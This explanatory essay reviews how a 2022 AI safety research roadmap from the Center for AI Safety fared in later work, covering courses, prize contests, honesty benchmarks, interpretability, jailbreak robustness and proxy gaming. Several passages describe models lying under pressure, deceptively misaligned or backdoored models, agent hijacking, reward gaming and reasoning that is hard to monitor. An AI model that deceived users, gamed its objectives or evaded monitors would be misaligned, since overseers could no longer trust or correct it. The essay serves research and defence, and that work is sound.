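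The course begins with an introduction to deep learning and a section on hazard analysis. Students then work through robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, defined almost as they are in the roadmap. They program methods for making models robust, detect anomalies and Trojans, and use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained to model ethics. The last section covers existential risk in general, and CAIS encourages students to judge the arguments for themselves. The roadmap ties every problem to existential risk from the start. The course is closer to the 2021 paper, since students can do much of the engineering before they have to form a view on extinction risk.

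Participants in ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme, tried the course first and gave CAIS feedback. In one version, students read the roadmap's section on robustness in the third week, alongside a technical paper on training models to resist attacks. CAIS later ran the course online for eight weeks and offered a $500 stipend to eligible students who finished. It again referred applicants to the roadmap to explain its approach.

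The organisers of the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences, recommended the 2021 paper as an overview of safety problems and the roadmap as an explanation of how those problems affect existential risk. They believed that no workshop at a top machine-learning conference had explicitly discussed existential risk before. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with the existing arguments.

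The second half of the prize money gave researchers a reason to think about extinction, which the 2021 paper had not done. But a researcher can add a few paragraphs about existential risk to a finished paper without changing the research.

### Prize competitions

Hendrycks and Woodside had argued that well-defined problems with prizes attached would attract researchers. *CAIS Field Building*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes two contests from 2022 but does not give their results. At ECCV, a computer-vision conference, CAIS gave three best-paper awards for work on attacks that people can see or that designers did not anticipate, which the roadmap had described as underexplored. The Trojan Detection Competition at NeurIPS tested how hard it is to find hidden functions in a model when they are designed to evade detection.

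The forecasting contest Autocast opened with a warm-up round in September 2022, and a Reddit post advertised $625,000 in prizes. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund had supported AI safety work, collapsed. On the contest's forum, hrosspet (2022), in *Source of funding*, asked whether any of CAIS's money came from FTX. The organisers did not answer directly, but replied in January 2023 that they were waiting for a funding decision from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and that CAIS would pay for a $125,000 round if necessary. The same user complained in *Competition deadline changed?* (2022) that the organisers had moved the warm-up deadline from February to June 2023 without telling participants on the forum. CAIS does not list Autocast among its past projects.

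The SafeBench contest, which ran from March 2024 to February 2025, is much better documented. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided $250,000 for new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Entrants had to distinguish safety clearly from capabilities. The contest kept robustness, monitoring and alignment as categories but replaced systemic safety with "safety applications". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the contest drew nearly 100 submissions. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

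Four of the eight winning benchmarks fit the roadmap's problems well:

- AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents through the data the agents read.
- JailBreakV tests attacks on models that take both text and images.
- BackdoorLLM covers Trojans in language models.
- Poser consists of 324 pairs of models, each with one consistently aligned model and one deceptively misaligned model. Researchers have to tell them apart using only the models' internals.

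Poser comes close to the small-scale treacherous turn that Hendrycks and Woodside hoped Trojan research would provide.

The other four mainly measure what models can do. Cybench has forty professional-level hacking tasks, and the US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic have used it to evaluate advanced models. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit forty critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. BioLP-bench tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols. The Situational Awareness Dataset has more than 13,000 questions that test what models know about themselves and their circumstances. A high score on any of these may be a warning, but the roadmap has no entry for measuring dangerous capabilities, and its entry on cyberdefence excludes automated tools for probing systems.

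None of the eight winners addresses power-averseness, moral decision-making or cooperative AI, though the roadmap gives all three its top marks for importance and neglectedness. Open contests tend to attract work that researchers already know how to do, so they are a poor way to start research on a problem that almost nobody works on.

### From research problems to sources of catastrophe

In a workshop talk published as *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) kept the four areas and rejected the search for a single solution to alignment. The first technical problem in the talk was proxy gaming, which the roadmap had left off its main list. Hendrycks described one way to study it. Researchers use real comparisons to train a "gold" reward model, which stands in for what people want. The gold model labels synthetic comparisons, which the researchers use to train a second, less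 accurate reward model as the proxy. Finally, they train a policy to score well on the proxy. If the policy's proxy score keeps rising while its gold score falls, the policy is gaming the proxy. CAIS was working on benchmarks for such experiments.

That June, Hendrycks and colleagues organised *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* around the ways a catastrophe might happen, rather than the research problems that might prevent it. In the paper's web version, the Center for AI Safety describes four sources of risk and recommends ways to reduce each.

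Malicious use includes engineered pandemics, propaganda and AI agents that someone deliberately releases with harmful goals. If many people have access to a powerful system, just one of them can do great damage. CAIS recommends restricting access to dangerous models, removing biological capabilities from general-purpose ones and making developers legally liable for harm.

In an AI race, companies and states cut corners because they fear falling behind. Each may be acting rationally even though all would prefer to slow down. Automated weapons could also turn a small incident into a war before people can intervene. CAIS proposes safety regulation, international agreements and possibly public control of general-purpose AI.

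Organisational risks can cause accidents even without competition. One of CAIS's examples is the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after NASA put launch schedules ahead of safety. In a less serious case, OpenAI researchers accidentally modified a language model so that it produced the worst possible output. CAIS suggests that developers appoint a chief risk officer, hire outsiders to look for hazards and devote a large share of research staff, perhaps 30%, to safety.

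The last source is rogue AIs, which might game proxies, drift from their original goals, seek power or deceive people. Meta trained its model CICERO to be honest, for instance, but the model still made false promises to its allies in the board game Diplomacy.

The sections on races and organisations continue the sociotechnical view most directly. They also partly answer the EA Forum reader who asked who would enforce a safety culture during a race. The 2021 paper relied mainly on making safety cheaper, but by 2023 CAIS also wanted regulation and legal liability to make unsafe development more expensive.

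Several of the twelve problems reappear in the overview as recommendations. CAIS recommends anomaly detection against misuse and cyberdefence against AI-enabled warfare. For rogue AIs, it recommends research on adversarial robustness, honesty, transparency and the removal of unwanted capabilities. Transparency is a surprising choice given its low ratings in the roadmap. Removing capabilities was not one of the twelve problems, but in 2024 CAIS released a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from models.

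CAIS had also become much more willing to talk about extinction in public. In 2023, it organised an open statement on the risk of extinction from AI. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In December 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook for readers outside machine learning. Its chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and collective action continue the sociotechnical view. An online course based on the book had 240 participants, according to CAIS's *AISN #45* (2024). Also in 2024, CAIS's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which the governor vetoed.

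### The agenda in 2025 and 2026

The table matches the roadmap's problems to papers in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research*, a list that runs to September 2026. The matching required some judgement because CAIS uses different labels from the roadmap's.

| Problem | Latest closely related paper | What happened to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | MACHIAVELLI, on trade-offs between rewards and ethical behaviour (2023) | No separate line of work |
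| Honest AI | MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy (2025) | Continues |
| Moral decision-making | MoReBench, on moral reasoning (2025) | Continues as "machine ethics" |
| Automated moral philosophy | None | No papers |
| Adversarial robustness | Safety Pretraining (2025) | Continues as "robustness" |
| Anomaly detection | Detection in real-world settings (2019) | No later paper with this label |
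| Interpretable uncertainty | AugMix, on robustness and uncertainty (2019) | No later paper with uncertainty in its title |
| Trojan models | None | Supported through competitions |
| Transparency | Representation Engineering (2023) | No later paper with this label |
| Cyberdefence | WMDP, on hazardous knowledge including cybersecurity (2024) | Absorbed into work on misuse |
| Improving epistemics | Reducing Political Manipulation (2026) | Moved from forecasting to political bias |
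| Cooperative AI | None | No papers |

The Center for AI Safety has most clearly continued the roadmap's work on honesty, moral decision-making and robustness. It now also has a project dedicated to proxy gaming, CheatBench (September 2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult.

CAIS still refuses to pursue research that makes models safer only by making them more capable. It has nevertheless produced several tests of general capability, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and the Remote Labor Index, which measures how far AI can automate remote work. CAIS argues that effective oversight requires knowing how capable AI systems are. Measuring a capability does not increase it, so these projects technically comply with the rule. But Hendrycks and Woodside argued that objective measures help machine-learning researchers make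 progress, and that presumably applies to capabilities as well as safety.

Much of the newer work concerns strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. They also recommend that states keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and strengthen their own economies and militaries. A 2026 paper considers whether a state or company could induce a rival's AI agents to betray that rival. Hendrycks had avoided the term "AGI" in 2021, but he was the first author of a 2025 paper that defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

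CAIS has also begun to study the wellbeing of AI systems. Its April 2026 paper on the subject, listed first among the featured research in its *Work overview*, measures which experiences models treat as good or bad for them, without claiming that the models are conscious. CAIS classes the paper as machine ethics, but it is about the wellbeing of the models themselves, whereas moral decision-making in the roadmap meant teaching models to care about the wellbeing of others.

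The organisation's stated purpose has widened too. In an early hiring notice, oliver z described a future in which most machine-learning researchers know the arguments about AI risk and a significant proportion work on safety. In the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, the mission also includes advocating safety standards, and Hendrycks says technical work alone is not enough.

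### Did the roadmap cause any of this?

CAIS's work overlaps with the roadmap in many places, but Hendrycks directs CAIS and co-wrote both the roadmap and the 2021 paper. The overlap may therefore reflect his continuing research programme rather than the roadmap's influence.

The dates fit that explanation. Hendrycks had worked on the course for eight months when CAIS announced it, so he began well before the roadmap appeared in June 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in the roadmap that they were already developing forecasting benchmarks, and Hendrycks and other colleagues published a forecasting paper twenty days later. Hendrycks's first paper on anomaly detection dates from 2016, and CAIS's list of machine-ethics papers goes back to 2020. The four research areas come from the 2021 paper. CAIS lists that paper and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* among its research, but not the roadmap.

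The NeurIPS workshop is the best evidence that the roadmap mattered. The organisers included cooperative AI among its topics, and the roadmap was the first to give that subject a full entry. They also needed an explicit account of existential risk, which the 2021 paper lacked. Even here, Hendrycks and Mazeika's companion paper, which appeared three days after the roadmap, could have served much the same purpose.

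There is less evidence that the roadmap influenced people outside CAIS. Readers debated it on the EA Forum, and Kay wrote exercises about Hendrycks's approach, though they were for a training programme in which Hendrycks led a stream. SafeBench attracted many outside researchers, but they could enter without reading the roadmap or agreeing with it.

CAIS has had a more measurable effect by giving researchers computing power. By the end of 2024, its cluster had supported around 350 researchers, who had produced 109 papers. That is substantial help for a small field, but 350 is far fewer than the third of all machine-learning researchers Hendrycks wanted working on safety.

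## How the roadmap's judgements compare with later research

Hendrycks and Woodside explain their rule against capabilities externalities in the fourth post of the sequence, just before the roadmap. They use "general capabilities" to mean abilities that help with almost any task, such as reasoning, planning and following instructions. Models with more of these abilities often score better on safety tests too, so a researcher can report progress on safety just by training a larger model. In a talk on 26 February 2023, Hendrycks made fun of researchers who use ten times as much data and then celebrate when a safety metric goes up.

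The post plots accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, against how well the same methods detect anomalies, measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal example. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Accuracy and AUROC rise together, but on the existing trend even 100% accuracy would bring AUROC to only about 88%. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that researchers need methods that detect anomalies better at any given level of accuracy. The 88% figure depends on the trend staying straight well beyond the data, but the plot does show that some methods beat the trend.

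The post also divides truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. It argues that safety researchers should work on calibration and honesty, because accuracy is a capability. The roadmap objects to training models on people's preferences between ways of doing a task because such preferences favour smarter models. The post adds that these preferences can be inconsistent, and that companies had already collected similar comparisons for years to improve translation, advertising and search.

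### Testing the rule

In 2024 CAIS checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. If B is the table of scores and PC₁ the list of weights, the score of model i is

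Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then used Spearman correlation to compare the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety benchmark. They called correlations below 40% low. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

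| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Resistance to flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
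| Calibration and accuracy together | Brier score | 95.5% (with accuracy) |
| Calibration alone | RMS calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Robustness to older adversarial text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The results support the objection to task preferences and the roadmap's advice against the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" term that shrinks as accuracy improves. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its refinement term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the model were instead always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, it would be equally well calibrated, but the term would be about 0.05.

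Hendrycks's own work on machine ethics fares less well in later results. More capable models do better on ETHICS, a benchmark he helped create. The fourth post predicted that research on ethical theories would be much less entangled with capability than research on task preferences. That seems to hold for tests of how models behave, such as MACHIAVELLI, but not for tests of what they know about ethics.

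A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary, objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves, because newer models tend to be more capable and have more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. Anyone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the figures might not hold for future models and called them a starting point for asking which problems will persist as models grow.

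The study shows whether more capable models score better on safety benchmarks, but the rule is about whether a safety method makes models more capable. A method can improve scores on a benchmark that is highly correlated with capability without making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues say that the Brier score can work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. Their correlations therefore help researchers choose problems, but anyone proposing a method still has to measure its effect on capability. They also left out transparency, anomaly detection and Trojans, which lacked established benchmarks, so they did not retest the claim behind the ImageNet plot.

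The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later began ranking leading models separately on capability and risk. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability but ninth on safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on capability and first on safety, with an average risk score of 33.6 out of 100.

### Does honesty improve with capability?

The roadmap treats honesty as separate from accuracy, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures it separately. Each of the 1,500 examples pairs a factual proposition with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a press statement where the truth would be inconvenient. The researchers also ask the model about the fact three times without pressure to establish what it believes. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions to check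 that the belief is consistent. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

Researchers tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%, and none of the leading models was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

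Part of that decline may come from the scoring. The honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, so a model scores higher if it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Some small models may therefore score well because they have no consistent belief to contradict.

A later LessWrong post, *smarter models lie less*, found the opposite trend when it compared MASK scores with three capability benchmarks. The correlation was 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, and 0.47 with LiveBench, a broad set of tasks. It was only 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, which could easily be chance. The samples were small (24 to 28 models), and the author suggests that safety training could explain the pattern.

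The top two models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard score about 96% for honesty, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95%. But these scores include responses that are evasive or reveal no clear belief, which make up between about 25% and 35% of the total. If that range applies to the leaders, they are explicitly honest only about 61% to 71% of the time. Size and recency do not fully explain the ranking, since Claude 3 Opus scores 79%, above both the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro.

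Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes models more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on realistic moral choices in which honesty had a downside. Models of several sizes and families were more honest when they reasoned before answering, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. However, the written reasoning was often a poor predictor of what a model then did. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a MASK-style study in which about 83% yielded to pressure and stronger reasoning did not ensure honesty. Both findings could be true, since a model weighing a moral choice is in a different situation from one whose instructions push it to lie.

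A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49* questioned whether MASK measures dishonesty, since more capable models may just be better at playing whatever role the prompt implies. Ren and colleagues have a partial answer. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. But a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that its statements were false. Role-playing still matters for safety if it produces a false press statement, though it is weaker evidence of whether a model would lie to protect its own plans.

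Hendrycks and Woodside were right to separate honesty from accuracy. Models with similar capabilities differ greatly in honesty, and developers can change how honest a model is. The evidence no longer supports a simple rule that larger models are less honest.

### Transparency

Some methods for making models more honest use their internal activity. In representation engineering, which CAIS introduced in 2023, researchers look for patterns of activity across a network that correspond to a concept such as honesty. Ren and colleagues ran the same inputs with honest and dishonest instructions, took the difference in the model's internal activity, and trained the model to shift its activity in the honest direction. This raised honesty by 6.6% in a small Llama 2 model and 13.1% in a larger one. Telling the models to be honest raised it by 12.2% and 8.8%, so instructions worked better than the training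 for the small model and worse for the larger one.

Newer versions work better. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three ways of adjusting internal activity raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest when the model was pushed to misstate known facts or facts in its instructions, and smaller for made-up statistics. This is useful control over one trait, but far short of understanding the whole model.

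Hendrycks remained sceptical of the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks from their parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Hiscott wrote that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. Google DeepMind had just given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the leading method, which try to break a network's activity into separate, understandable features. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was much more hopeful and expected something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

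Interpretability researchers later moved part of the way towards Hendrycks's position. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had also moved over the past year, from trying to understand networks fully to research likely to help safety work at once or within 18 months.

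Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of current safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly have therefore become more urgent. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including when they attacked real computer systems.

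The lowest mark for tractability therefore looks about right for fully explaining a network but too low for detecting or changing particular traits. Hendrycks and Woodside would have done better to rate these goals separately.

### Robustness to attack

In 2022, most research on adversarial robustness dealt with images. For language models, the main practical concern is now jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. *Safetywashing* suggests that greater capability does not solve this problem, since more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less well. They did better on older tests built from tricky or altered text. Similarly, more capable vision models did better on naturally difficult photographs but not on deliberate attacks. These results support the roadmap's case for keeping robustness on its list of research problems, but only if researchers choose tests that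 a larger model will not pass automatically.

Defences remain very uneven. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the safety research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest, but the results for the other two were very different. An attacker can try another model, so good safeguards at one company protect the public less than its test results suggest. The size of the gap also suggests that some developers are not using defences that others already have. That is a problem of incentives as much as research, as the sociotechnical view would predict.

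Testing has improved. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find as many weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Such a system helps defenders find weaknesses faster, but they still have to fix them.

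### Cyberdefence

Cyberdefence was the only problem in the roadmap with the top mark for tractability, and later defensive uses of language models are consistent with that rating. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists two. One is a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that opt in. The other is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Anthropic says language models are making this feasible on a much larger scale. A proof covers only the properties someone chose to state, but within those limits it can rule out whole classes of attack.

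The second use falls outside the roadmap's scope, because Hendrycks and Woodside excluded tools that probe systems for weaknesses. General-purpose models make that exclusion even harder to apply, because they can attack as well as defend. *Safetywashing* found that more capable models tended to know more that could help with a cyberattack, with a correlation of −86.0% between capability and a lack of such knowledge.

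This makes the roadmap's boundary between defensive and offensive work hard to maintain, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Proofs are safer, since showing that a program lacks a certain flaw does little to help an attacker. For most other work, keeping defense separate from offense now depends on who can access a model and what its safeguards block.

### Cooperation between AI systems

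There is less evidence on cooperative AI. The closest test in *Safetywashing* is MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games labelled to show, among other things, when a player's action harms other characters. More capable models behaved worse. This is evidence against the argument, which Ren and colleagues list as unreliable, that smarter AI systems will cooperate by default because more intelligent people tend to. But characters in a text game are not other AI systems, so the result is weak evidence about the risk raised in the roadmap, that systems serving different owners could end up in conflict.

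### Proxy gaming

Proxy gaming was not on the roadmap's list, but Hendrycks put it first among the technical problems in his talk eight months later. His remedies were still robustness and anomaly detection. He mentioned one study in which the designers rewarded an agent for average speed. Small models did what the designers wanted, but larger ones gamed the measure. Besides the experiments with a "gold" reward model, CAIS was developing a benchmark in which a neural network assigns the rewards in a simulated environment. An agent trains on those rewards, and researchers then use the true rewards to check whether it has learned to exploit the network's mistakes.

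Leaving proxy gaming off the list was a mistake, even if its remedies come from other areas. In the speed example, the measure looked sound until larger models trained on it. Testing with jailbreaks or unusual inputs would probably not have revealed the problem.
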